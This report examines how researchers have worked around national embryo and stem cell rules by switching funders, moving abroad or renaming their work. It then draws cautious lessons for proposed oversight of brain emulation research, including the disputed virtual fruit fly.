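# Regulatory arbitrage in embryo and stem cell research, and what it warns about overseeing brain emulation

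## What are regulatory arbitrage and brain emulation, and why connect them?

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that a weaker rule applies, without changing the activity's substance. The term is most common in tax and finance, but the practice also has a long history in human embryo and stem cell research. Countries have different rules about what scientists may do to embryos, and scientists, money and cells cross borders.

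Whole-brain emulation is a much younger field. It aims to build a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail, not only its outputs. No one has yet emulated even a mouse brain, but some philosophers think that an emulated animal might suffer, and a few have asked whether an outside body should approve such work in advance. That kind of approval would create a review gate, a point that a research programme may not pass until an independent body has approved the next step.

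Review gates for brain emulation are still proposals. If one were adopted, it would face the same problem that embryo rules have faced for decades, because a team that dislikes a rule can often find a lawful way to work outside it. The history of embryo research shows how this happened in biology. Any lessons for emulation are inferences, since almost no such rules exist yet and no emulation project is known to have moved to avoid one.

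### Arbitrage and its five routes

In an abstract posted on TaxProf Blog (*Fleischer*, 2010), the law professor Victor Fleischer described regulatory arbitrage as restructuring a deal to exploit "a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment". *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) describes the same gap as one between a transaction's economic substance and its legal treatment. The idea extends fairly easily to laboratories, where the substance is the experiment and the treatment is how a statute or a grant contract applies to it.

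In this report, an early embryo is a human embryo in its first days after fertilisation, when it is a barely visible ball of cells. Researchers can take cells from an embryo about five days old and grow an embryonic stem cell line, a self-renewing culture that a laboratory can freeze, copy and ship. This normally destroys the embryo, which is the reason for much of the controversy over the research. The 14-day limit, which varies between countries, forbids researchers to grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. An embryo model is a structure grown from stem cells that resembles an embryo but did not come from fertilisation.

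Work that a rule restricts can continue by five routes:

1. Change the funder. A laboratory that may not spend a government grant on an experiment pays for it with a private donor's money, sometimes in the same building.
2. Move the restricted step. The team stays at home while a partner abroad carries out the one operation that home rules forbid, such as deriving a cell line. The cells then come back by courier.
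3. Move the people. A scientist takes a post in a more permissive country, or a company opens a laboratory there.
4. Move the customer. A clinic sits in a lenient jurisdiction and the patients fly to it.
5. Rename the activity. Nothing travels. If a statute defines an embryo as the product of fertilisation, a team growing embryo models may be outside the statute however closely the models resemble embryos.

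Jurisdiction shopping is regulatory arbitrage by choosing the country or state in which to act, whether by moving the step, the people or the customer. Regulatory arbitrage is also possible without crossing a border, by changing the funder or renaming the activity.

How researchers can avoid a rule depends on the kind of rule. A funding condition applies only to those who take a particular funder's money, so they can escape it by switching funders. A statutory licence is a permission that the law requires of everyone in the territory, whoever pays for the work. Researchers can avoid needing one by leaving the territory, unless the country also has an extraterritorial rule, which is a law that applies to its citizens, residents or companies when they act abroad.

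Arbitrage in this sense is legal where it is done, whereas a scientist who forges an ethics approval, or secretly does forbidden work in their own country, is breaking the law. The two need different remedies, because inspectors and courts can deal with a forged approval but can do little about an experiment that a neighbouring country allows. Arbitrage is also not always wrong, because the stricter rule may be the mistaken one. Whether anyone was harmed has to be judged case by case.

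### How an emulation would be made

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the fullest recent survey of the field, divides the work into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and running a model built from both.

Researchers record brain activity while the animal is alive. Scalp electrodes and brain scanners cover the whole brain but cannot pick out single neurons, so researchers insert fine electrodes into the tissue or use microscopes to watch fluorescent indicators that light up when cells are active. They can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light and see how the rest respond, which gives evidence of causation as well as correlation. They later use the recordings to help set the model's parameters and to test whether the finished model reproduces the recorded activity.

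Researchers map a brain after death, and the process destroys it. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick and image each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them. However, an electron microscope captures little about the molecules at each connection that help determine its strength.

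The last stage happens in a computer, where each neuron becomes a small set of equations. In a simple version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the cell adds up its incoming signals, the total drains away over time, and the cell fires when the total crosses a threshold. More elaborate versions model the ion channels in the cell's membrane. Researchers tune the model until it reproduces recorded activity, then test it against recordings they didn't use for tuning. They may also connect it to a simulated or robotic body.

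Nobody has all the ingredients for emulating any animal's brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best recordings cover about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. Complete connectomes exist for the worm and the fruit fly, but in mice and humans the densely mapped pieces are each about a cubic millimetre. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in Seattle where one of the survey's authors works, reported estimates of three to eight years for full fly and zebrafish emulations and a few decades for a human one.

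The field is also tiny. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if related work in neuroscience, hardware and software is included. They acknowledge that these numbers are hard to estimate, but if they are roughly right, a few dozen people changing employer or country would be a noticeable share of the field.

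### Emulation and simulation

Zanichelli and colleagues, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, distinguish emulation from simulation, though people often use the words interchangeably. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons.

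They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, because the diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

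The phrase "at a chosen level of biophysical detail" in the definition is awkward because no one knows which details matter. They may include hormones, the chemicals that modulate whole circuits, and the glial cells that surround neurons. The survey therefore grades models on seven dimensions, including the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types and the capacity of connections to change, and sets a minimum on them for a "minimal brain emulation". A model that meets the minimum is a candidate but may still be inaccurate. The survey reserves "whole brain" for models with at least 90 percent of the neurons.

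Current labels do not follow these definitions. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project, announced in November, to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The project calls the result a digital twin. Since the imaging is non-invasive and cannot resolve single neurons, the model would be a simulation by the survey's definition. A rule that applied to "emulations" would not cover it, probably rightly. But the same rule might also fail to cover a real emulation whose makers called it a digital twin, which is the simplest form of the renaming route.

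### The disputed fly

The argument over labels became public in March 2026, when Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, released a video of a virtual fruit fly walking, grooming and feeding. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote that they had "uploaded a fruit fly."

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how a simulated fly brain controls a simulated body. The brain is a leaky integrate-and-fire model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, built from the adult fly connectome. The body is a separate, previously published model with 87 joints that moves in a physics engine. Events in the virtual world, such as sugar touching a leg, activate the matching sensory neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, the system translates the activity of a few output neurons into commands such as "turn" or "groom", the body moves,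 and the cycle repeats.

Press reports, including The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, gave the model's size as about 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Eon itself puts the count at about 140,000 neurons. The lower figure is close to 90 percent of the 139,255 neurons in the published map, so by neuron count alone the model meets or exceeds the survey's threshold for a whole brain.

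Critics objected to the claim that a fly had been uploaded, not to the numbers. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that the brain model never works the legs. It sends something like "go forward" to a controller that can already produce walking, which replaces the roughly 15,000 neurons of the fly's nerve cord. Replacing the connectome with a short script (if dusty, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise walk) would produce much the same video. The Carboncopies Foundation, in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, makes the related point that the test of an emulation is correspondence, meaning that its neurons should fire in the patterns found in a living fly, whether or not the simulated fly reaches the food.

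Eon concedes much of this. It says in its post that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, that the team chose some links between brain and body by hand, and that the visual activity shown in the video is "somewhat decorative". But Andregg stood by the larger claim when The Verge put the objections to him for *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026). He replied that uploading comes in levels and that his group thinks the fly is "conscious in a limited sense".

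The critics have the better case on the published evidence. The 2024 brain model predicted which neurons respond to certain stimuli, so it probably captures some of the fly's causal structure. But the demonstration adds no evidence that the internal dynamics match a fly's, and calling it an emulation means claiming that they do.

In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain) announced a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system. The map contains more than 166,000 neurons, includes the nerve cord that Eon's model lacked, and is free for anyone to download. TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026) reported that within days a software engineer, Alex Wormuth, had connected the map to the video game Doom. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons as a training signal.

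### Why anyone would want a gate

The usual starting point is an argument by Anders Sandberg, then a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. If an emulation has essentially the same internal causal structure as the original brain, and if minds depend on that structure, then an emulated mouse may have whatever experiences a mouse has, but there is no agreed way to check. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, therefore proposes a principle of analogy for virtual animals, under which we should assume that an emulation could have the mental properties of the animal it copies and treat it accordingly. Under this principle, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, pinching the emulated tail is cruel in the same way.

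In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg called this a "better safe than sorry" strategy and suggested giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems. The argument is about risk, so it does not require believing that software feels pain. Its weak point is the premise that causal structure is enough for consciousness. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) cites the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's objection that consciousness may depend on the electrical and chemical hardware of neurons, which a model at the level of whole neurons would miss. The objection makes suffering less likely but does not rule it out, and a computer could repeat any suffering by running the same model thousands of times.

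Researchers rely on their own judgement when they give an emulation painkillers or leave out its pain circuits. A review gate would require someone else to check before the work continues. Sandberg expects animal emulations to come before human ones, so the move from insects to mammals, for instance, would be a natural point for such a review.

Chomanski is sceptical of licensing people who create emulations, of monitoring afterwards, and of review boards like those for human and animal research. He argues that the evidence that review boards protect research subjects is thin, and that interest groups can capture licensing bodies. He also rejects an outright ban, partly because it could feed a black market. He prefers competing protection agencies that emulated people could hire, though he says this would probably not work for emulated animals. By contrast, *Provisionally Preventive Digital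 Minds Governance* proposes preventing the creation of digital minds, but only for as long as certain conditions hold.

### What the law has so far

No statute appears to require independent approval specifically for a brain emulation, though a systematic search of national laws might turn one up. Chomanski quotes the philosopher John Basl, who wrote in 2013 that research on artificial consciousness had no oversight designed to protect its subjects.

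Ordinary research ethics rules cover recording from live mice or human volunteers, but not running the resulting model. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) cites a supercomputer study of Parkinson's disease that remarked in passing that virtual interventions, unlike those on patients, have no limitations. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) finds a similar gap for software models of living people. A clinic or an employer that simulates someone's reactions may not be doing "research" in the legal sense, in which case the duties attached to research don't apply. The paper recommends review in proportion to risk.

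Legislators have so far focused more on legal status. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) discusses American bills that would prohibit recognizing AI systems as persons, and proposes a clause that would require a review if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had materially changed. Neither the bills nor the clause would require a laboratory to seek permission before running a model.

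Specialists aren't pressing for a statute either. *Digital minds governance* reports interviews with 29 experts, held between February and April 2026, about digital minds in general, a category wider than emulation. Almost all opposed legislation for now, a few had mixed views, and one supported it in some form. They feared locking in a framework that would be hard to reverse and damaging the field's credibility by raising false alarms, and they were unsure which policies would help. The interviewers had picked people they expected to have useful views, so the results describe a small group of specialists rather than the whole profession.

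Someone who opposes early legislation could still support a gate that a funder or university imposes on its own. It would be much quicker to set up and correct than a law. But because it would be a funding condition or something close to one, it would bind only researchers who stayed with that funder or university. Eon is a start-up, and private donors are paying for Stanford's digital twin.

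## How do embryo and stem cell rules differ from country to country?

Countries that permit research on human embryos usually stop it at 14 days. On about day 15, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears and the embryo begins gastrulation, forming the three layers of cells that later become its organs. Britain put the limit into law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it. Growing an embryo for longer is a criminal offence in Britain (Jackson, 2024, *Regulating embryo models in the UK*).

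Despite the shared 14-day limit, countries differ widely in what they allow before day 14 and in who must ask permission. Martani and Eichinger (2025) compared seven European countries for the Swiss health office in *Governance of research with supernumerary embryos, stem cells and embryo-models*. They found Germany and Italy among the strictest, with total bans on embryo research, and Belgium, Sweden and the United Kingdom the most permissive. *What counts as an embryo?* (Sawai, Ishida and colleagues, 2026) covers six Asian jurisdictions, including China and Singapore. In Australia, a committee of the National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) issues licences.

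The United States regulates embryonic stem cell research mostly by attaching conditions to government funding, according to The New Atlantis' *Overview of International Human Embryonic Stem Cell Laws* (2012), which also lists some of the penalties in other countries. The Charlotte Lozier Institute, an American anti-abortion group, complains in *The Treatment of Human Embryos Created through IVF* that the United States has virtually no rules on how fertility clinics treat embryos.

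| Country | Who needs permission, and for what | Latest day | Penalty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Anyone doing research on human embryos, from the national regulator | 14, or the primitive streak if earlier | Criminal offence to pass the limit | Jackson |
| Germany | No embryo research; users of imported stem cell lines need approval | None | Criminal offence; up to three years' prison for unapproved imports (2012) | Martani and Eichinger; The New Atlantis |
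| Italy | No embryo research; no law on imported lines | None | Prison for some offences, with ten to twenty years for reproductive cloning (2012) | Martani and Eichinger; The New Atlantis |
| United States | No federal licence; conditions on federal money; state laws vary | No federal limit | Loss of federal money | The New Atlantis |
| China | Research teams, from an ethics committee, under ministry guidelines | 14 | Weak enforcement in 2012; stronger criminal law since | Sawai and colleagues; The New Atlantis |
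| Australia | Anyone creating or using human embryos for research, from the NHMRC committee | 14, or the equivalent stage | Offences under two statutes | NHMRC |
| Singapore | Anyone doing research on human embryos, from an ethics board and the Director of Medical Services | 14 | Fines, prison or both | Sawai and colleagues |

Singapore has long had a reputation as a permissive hub. In 2002 its Bioethics Advisory Committee endorsed making new stem cell lines from spare embryos and, case by case, from cloned ones. But a team there now needs two approvals before it works with embryos. Singapore would still attract scientists who want to do a wider range of research, but those who want to avoid seeking approval would do better with private money in a lenient American state.

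### Four kinds of gap

The simplest difference between countries is the threshold they set for permitted research. Research on a ten-day-old embryo is a crime in Germany but can be licensed in Britain. More differences of this kind may appear soon, because several bodies want to raise the age limit for embryos used in research. In 2024 the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses embryo research in Britain, recommended extending the limit to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, proposed 30 days, which would let researchers watch the neural tube close and the first organs form. Each team would have to justify its own time limit, and the HFEA would enforce that limit as a condition of the licence.

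In 2023 the Dutch Health Council recommended extending the limit on embryo research from 14 to 28 days, but Martani and Eichinger report that the Dutch government does not intend to change the rule for now. Britain hasn't changed its law either. If Britain moved to 30 days and the Netherlands stayed at 14, two neighbouring countries with strong embryo research would have limits more than two weeks apart.

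In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, criticised the British proposal to extend the 14-day limit on embryo research. When Parliament set the limit, it restricted scientists very little because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than a few days. Scientists began asking for an extension once they could reach the limit, and Smajdor thinks the medical benefits they promise are speculative. Robin Lovell-Badge, a developmental biologist at the Francis Crick Institute, welcomed the proposal because so little is known about how embryos develop between days 14 and 30.

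Smajdor is right about the order of events, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics gives the same history. The extension could still be right, but this history makes decades of obedience to the 14-day limit weak evidence that scientists will obey a limit that requires them to give something up. A limit on emulating mammals would be just as easy to accept today, because nobody can emulate one yet.

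Countries can also share a threshold but apply it to different things, because they define an embryo differently. South Korea and Taiwan define it by fertilisation, Japan defines it by its capacity to develop into an individual in the womb, and China has no statutory definition.

Other rules cover only some researchers or organizations. The American funding conditions are the best-known example. China's 2003 guidelines on embryonic stem cells were similarly limited, at least in 2012, when The New Atlantis reported that the science ministry's funding committees enforced them and that they did not apply to the minority of research funded by others. This gap may have narrowed, since China's 2025 guidelines for organoids (miniature organ-like tissues) and embryo models are binding in practice, according to Sawai and colleagues. Malaysia's national ethics committees mainly supervise public institutions.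 Sawai and colleagues warn that private companies there could sell unproven treatments, or test chemicals on embryo models, without rigorous ethical review.

Finally, a country can forbid making stem cell lines without forbidding their use. Italy bans all embryo research, which rules out making embryonic stem cell lines, but it has no law on importing them. Some Italian scientists import lines, and opponents accuse them of crimes. Officials have excluded such work from public funding, and scientists who challenged the exclusion in court lost. Singapore's research law has a milder version of this gap. It generally covers material that can be traced to a donor, so it leaves out most lines that laboratories can buy ready-made.

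Dutch law prohibits creating embryos for research and also prohibits using embryos created for that purpose abroad, so a Dutch laboratory cannot get around the ban by importing them.

### Germany's cut-off date

Germany chose a compromise between Italy's silence and the Dutch ban. Its Embryo Protection Act allows embryos to be used only to bring about a pregnancy, so German laboratories may not make embryonic stem cell lines. The Stem Cell Act of 2002 bans importing and using such lines, with exceptions. A laboratory may import a line that was derived legally abroad before a fixed date, from an embryo left over from fertility treatment, with the donors' consent and without payment. The research must also serve an important aim that other methods cannot achieve. The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health institute, decides on each application after consulting a nine-member ethics commission.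 It has granted about 200 approvals since the act came into force, nine of them in 2024.

The cutoff date is there to stop German demand from causing the destruction of embryos in other countries. Without it, a German laboratory could order a new line from a foreign partner, who would destroy an embryo to fill the order. Because the date is in the past, every eligible line already exists, so no German order can lead anyone to destroy an embryo to fill it. According to a legal scholar cited by Martani and Eichinger, the reasoning was that the earlier destruction was an injustice nobody could undo, and that German researchers should not be completely excluded from promising work because of it.

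This works only if the date does not change. The original date was 1 January 2002, and in 2008 parliament moved it to 1 May 2007 to keep German scientists competitive, according to The New Atlantis. After the change, a foreign laboratory could supply Germany with a line it had made in 2005, which the original date had ruled out. Anyone who makes a line today might hope that parliament will move the date again, although it has not done so in the 18 years since.

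Pressure to move the date again is growing because the old lines were not made or cultured to current standards, which limits what researchers can do with them. In a 2023 survey commissioned by the German stem cell network, about half of respondents supported reforming the two laws, while roughly 30 percent opposed liberalisation. Some of the discontent comes from the contradiction of allowing imports while banning production at home. Germany also has an estimated 50,000 or more frozen surplus embryos, which clinics may discard but researchers may not study.

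A cut-off date is a clever rule for anything that people can copy, because it separates using an old copy from paying for a new original. But it also ties research to ageing material, so lawmakers who set one should expect requests to move it.

### Embryo models and the problem of renaming

One kind of embryo model, the blastoid, resembles an embryo at about day five, when it is a ball of cells, and includes the outer layer that would form the placenta. Another, the gastruloid, resembles a somewhat later embryo, around gastrulation, but may lack the supporting tissues. According to *Organoid Ethical Typology*, laws on embryo research do not apply to either in most jurisdictions.

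Researchers have good reasons to use these models besides avoiding the law. Donated embryos are scarce, while a laboratory can make thousands of models and standardise them by gene editing. Current models also differ from embryos in ways that may matter, and nobody knows whether one could develop into a baby. Working with them is therefore not regulatory arbitrage in the full sense, though it gets closer to it as the models become more like embryos.

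Sweden has the clearest gap. Luijkx, Ashtar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond integration* that its statute covers research on human eggs that have been fertilised or given the nucleus of another cell. An embryo model starts from neither, so the statute doesn't cover it, however far it develops. Smer, Sweden's national council on medical ethics, argues in its *Letter on human embryo models and human embryo research* that an entity with ethically relevant properties deserves appropriate treatment "no matter what it is called".

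British law has a vaguer definition with much the same result. The 1990 act defines an embryo as "a live human embryo", which is circular, and the HFEA works on the assumption that models are not embryos. British scientists therefore need no licence to make a model and face no legal limit on how long they grow it. According to Jackson, even transferring one to a womb would not be illegal, though plainly unethical. Cambridge Reproduction and the Progress Educational Trust, a charity, published a voluntary code of practice in 2024.

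A court could still change this. In 2003 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that embryos made by cloning came under the act, although Parliament did not have them in mind when it passed the law. Jackson thinks stretching the act again to cover models would strain it. Ministers can also add to the definition by regulation, but as of 2024 they had never done so. This power is inflexible, because anything they add comes under the full licensing regime.

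Dutch law defines an embryo as a cell or group of cells with the capacity to develop into a human being. This avoids Sweden's problem, but the only direct test of that capacity in an embryo model would be to put the model in a womb, which nobody could ethically do. Holm (2025), in *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research*, thinks the Dutch definition plausibly covers some models, while Luijkx and colleagues say that present ones fall outside it. A Dutch bill would settle the question by adding models that fully mimic an intact embryo.

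Australia's definition is the widest of these. It includes any human entity that arises from fertilisation or "any other process that initiates organised development" and that could reach the primitive streak stage. In 2020, researchers told the licensing committee that they had made blastoids from reprogrammed skin cells. *Three-Dimensional Models of Implantation Using Human Stem Cells* reports that further experiments stopped in June while the committee considered the law. The committee decided that the blastoids were embryos. In October 2022 it issued the first licence, for up to 117,010 of them, with specific consent from the people whose cells the team used.

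The Australian committee reached the opposite conclusion in 2023 about one kind of gastruloid, because it lacked some of the tissues that support an embryo and so was not an "intact conceptus". The committee also had to reinterpret the 14-day limit, because a model has no day of fertilisation to count from and can skip stages or develop at an unusual pace. It therefore compares the model's form and molecules with those of a normal embryo at 14 days. This is more complicated than counting days. *Morally relevant features warranting ethical oversight in human stem cell-based embryo models* quotes Mary Warnock, who chaired the committee behind the British law, as saying that "everyone can count to 14".

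The Nuffield Council on Bioethics cites Australia as a warning and says that the country's interpretation effectively halted this research. The work remained legally possible under the 2022 licence, but researchers had waited more than two years for it in a fast-moving field. The council would rather declare models legally distinct from embryos, ban implanting the models and try lighter forms of oversight.

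Japan has already done something similar. It decided that current human embryo models are not embryos, but it still regulates them. Under guidelines in force since April 2026, researchers who work with these models must pass an ethics review and notify the ministry, which publishes the notifications. The guidelines set no maximum number of days for culture, but each team must define the shortest culture period its research needs.

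### What a law on emulation would have to define

Judging from the embryo cases, a definition of brain emulation by origin would be the easiest to write but would probably fail as Sweden's has. If a statute covered "a model built from a scanned brain", a team could combine partial maps from several animals, or train a model on recordings from living animals, and argue that it had scanned no particular brain.

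A definition by potential, such as "a program capable of suffering", would address what people care about, but it would be even harder to apply than the Dutch definition. Biologists know what result they would look for if they could ethically transfer an embryo model to a womb. There is no agreed result to look for in software, and running an emulation to find out whether it can suffer might itself cause suffering.

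Live Science's *Should we rethink our legal definition of a human embryo?* reports that in 2023 an international group proposed defining an embryo by its combined potential to form a fetus, with "tipping points" at which a model would legally become an embryo. BioNews' *New legal definition of embryo proposed* notes that this would exclude every model made by then. That may be right for present embryo models, but a similar definition of emulation would leave the first real case open to dispute over whether it had reached the tipping point.

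The remaining option is a list of observable features, which is roughly how the Australian committee works. For emulation, these might include the number of neurons, the accuracy of the wiring and the match with recorded activity. An inspector could check them, but the list may be wrong. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines influence laboratories worldwide, introduced a distinction between "integrated" models, which have the supporting tissues, and "non-integrated" ones. It dropped the distinction in 2025, after some models had developed in complex ways without cell types that experts had thought necessary. A fixed threshold also gives developers a reason to stop just below it. If a law adopted the 90 percent of neurons that Zanichelli and colleagues require for a "whole brain", a developer could avoid the law by building 89 percent.

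A checklist still seems the best of these choices, provided that a committee can revise it and researchers can ask for a ruling before they start. Japan's example suggests starting with light duties for a broad class of brain models, so that less depends on whether a model counts as an emulation. Britain's unused ministerial power suggests that being able to widen a definition is of little use if everything added to it must fall under the strictest rules.

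### One experiment in seven countries

Suppose a privately funded team wants to take a five-day-old embryo left over from fertility treatment, with the couple's consent, and make a stem cell line from it to study heart disease. Germany and Italy ban this. Britain and Australia require a licence, and Singapore requires its two approvals. China's national guidelines require approval from the team's ethics committee. The United States has no federal licence for this work, though a state might have its own rules.

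If the team makes the cell line in Britain this year, it can freeze the cells and offer them to colleagues abroad. A German laboratory could not legally use them, because they were derived too recently. Italy has no statute on importing them, but an Italian laboratory could not expect public money for the work.

The answers change again if the team starts with a blastoid. Australia still requires a licence. In Singapore the position is unclear, because the statutory definition includes embryos that begin developing "by other means" and no court has decided what that covers. China's 2025 guidelines require ethics review and forbid implantation. In Britain the team does not need a licence and may keep the blastoid growing past the equivalent of day 14, which would be a crime with a donated embryo.

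## What happened when the United States withheld federal money?

Since 1996, American scientists in many states have been free to make new embryonic stem cell lines, but not with federal money. This makes the United States the clearest example of scientists changing funders to continue restricted work, and several research teams have measured what followed.

### A rule about money

Congress's first restriction was the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, which it has attached to the health department's budget every year since 1996. The amendment bars federal funds for creating human embryos for research and for research that destroys them. Congress later used a budget bill in the same way to stop the Food and Drug Administration from reviewing trials of edited embryos. The Dickey-Wicker Amendment does not restrict privately funded research. When James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin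 isolated the first human embryonic stem cells in 1998, the company Geron paid for the work because the federal government could not, according to *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006).

Once the cells existed, government lawyers found a way for the government to fund research on them. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) describes a 1999 legal opinion that stem cells are not embryos. Under that opinion, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, could pay for experiments on a stem cell line as long as someone else had paid to derive it. NIH issued guidelines based on the opinion in August 2000 and invited applications, but it called off the first review meeting in April 2001 while the new administration of George W. Bush reconsidered.

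On 9 August 2001 Bush announced a compromise. Federal money could support research on lines that already existed, where "the life or death decision has already been made", but not on any line made later, whoever had paid for it. This cut-off date was like Germany's but applied only to federal money, so states, companies and charities could still spend their own money as they liked.

This policy brought the first federal grants to the field, though people often call it a ban. The President's Council on Bioethics complained in *Monitoring Stem Cell Research* (2004) that some critics and some supporters had misunderstood the policy from the day of the speech. It was more generous than earlier practice, since NIH had not yet awarded any grants for human embryonic stem cell research, but stricter than the 2000 guidelines, which would have covered new lines made with private money. The sums were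 small. In 2005 the federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cell research, out of roughly $550 million for stem cell research of all kinds.

Scientists soon found the list of eligible lines too short. NIH registered 78, but only 21 were available, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009). Laboratories had grown all the approved lines on mouse cells, which made it harder to turn discoveries into treatments. A study of nine lines also found serious abnormalities as the lines aged. Congress voted in July 2006 to make newer lines eligible, and Bush vetoed the bill the next day. Barack Obama ended the cut-off by executive order on 9 March 2009. The Dickey-Wicker Amendment remains in force, so federal money still cannot pay for deriving a line.

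Federal oversight of this research mostly came with federal grants, so a laboratory that used only private money largely avoided it. State laws still applied, and in 2005 the National Academy of Sciences published guidelines, which each university interpreted for itself.

### Keeping the money apart

Few universities could simply switch to private money, because federal grants had already paid for many of their buildings, microscopes and salaries. Kenney's *How to Conduct Non-Federal Stem Cell Research*, a guide for universities on the website of the university association COGR, explains that compliance usually depended on whether the money or equipment in a project could be traced to a federal source. Universities plainly could not charge an NIH grant for work on an unapproved line, but shared overheads were harder to judge.

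NIH made compliance easier in March 2002 by posting advice that simple bookkeeping would keep academic researchers within the policy, according to *US stem cell rules clarified* (Brickley, 2002). But Furman and colleagues write that scientists with both federal and non-federal funding had to run physically separate laboratories. The NIH advice suggests that the separation was more a precaution than a legal requirement, but universities had good reason to be cautious. California Healthline's *Federal Funding Rules Complicate Stem Cell Research* reported that a violation could bring civil or criminal penalties or endanger a university's federal funding, which made up nearly two-thirds of university research budgets.

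Universities differed in how strictly they separated federally funded work from other stem cell research. The stem cell institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, divided costs according to the time its researchers spent on approved and unapproved lines. At the Burnham Institute in La Jolla, Jeanne Loring designed labels to show which funder's money had bought each piece of equipment. Harvard kept whole laboratories apart. The Scientist's *Universities Segregate Stem Cell Research* found institutions in six states facing the problem as private and state money arrived.

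Some scientists decided that the separation was not worth the trouble. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute, who studied how embryonic stem cells become brain cells, said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his effort in the field because it took time and resources from other work. Each new funder also brought its own restrictions and reporting requirements, as Johnston points out in *Americas Stem Cell Mess*.

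A funder that required brain emulation projects to pass a review would probably face the same accounting problem. A team could run approved and unapproved models on the same computers, using the same connectome, and the funder would have to decide how much sharing would bring the unapproved work under its rule.

### Who paid instead

Private money arrived first. Geron continued to support Thomson's laboratory, and universities including Cornell, Johns Hopkins and Stanford received private pledges of more than $10 million each. Harvard founded its Stem Cell Institute in 2004 and had about $50 million in donor support by 2006. Nobody kept a full count of private funding, but Furman and colleagues estimate that it roughly matched public funding in the years after Bush's speech.

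Several states funded the research themselves, with California committing the most. In November 2004, 59 percent of its voters approved Proposition 71, which authorised the state to raise about $3 billion over ten years by selling bonds. That was some $300 million a year, more than ten times what the federal government spent on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005, although the state money could also support other stem cell research. Lawsuits delayed the bonds, and the new state institute did not make its first grants, worth $12.1 million, until April 2006. New Jersey had been the first state to award grants, giving $5 million in December 2005. Connecticut promised $100 million over ten years, and Illinois and Maryland set up smaller programmes.

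These states wanted to replace federal money and to attract scientists and companies. Supporters of Proposition 71 commissioned a study that forecast direct economic benefits of $6.4 billion to $12.6 billion for California. Other states restricted the research. Louisiana banned research that destroys embryos and gave embryos the legal status of "juridical persons". The federal policy therefore left American scientists able to choose between states with different rules.

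### How much research the country lost

In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (2015), Vakili, McGahan and colleagues give the fullest count of publications. They found 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the Scopus database, published between 1999 and 2010. They compared these with about 78,000 papers on other stem cells and 13,813 on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that was also discovered in the late 1990s but caused no comparable controversy. If the federal policy had held Americans back, the American share of papers should have been lower in human embryonic stem cell research than in the other two fields.

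They sorted other countries by policy into 34 "flexible" ones, such as Britain, Israel and Singapore, and ten "constrained" ones, such as Germany, Italy and Japan. The table gives each group's share of the papers from 1999 onward (from 1998 for RNA interference).

| Authors' location | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
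| Flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The American share of papers on other stem cells is 31 percent if the count starts in 1980, as in Vakili and colleagues' main comparison. On either figure, Americans did at least as well in the restricted field as in the unrestricted ones. The constrained countries did much worse. Germany, for example, produced 8 percent of papers on other stem cells but only 4 percent of those on embryonic ones. Many of these countries had restrictions in law, so the contrast is consistent with statutes limiting research more than funding conditions do.

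Within the United States, the research became concentrated in the states that paid for it. Output followed similar trends in all states until about 2007. It then rose steeply in the five states that had begun funding the research in 2005 or 2006 (California, Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts and New Jersey) and fell in the states that never funded it. New York and Maryland, which started later, lost ground at first and then recovered. California produced 30 percent of the American papers. Some of this would have happened anyway, because states with strong universities were more likely to offer money, but the timing suggests that the funding had an effect.

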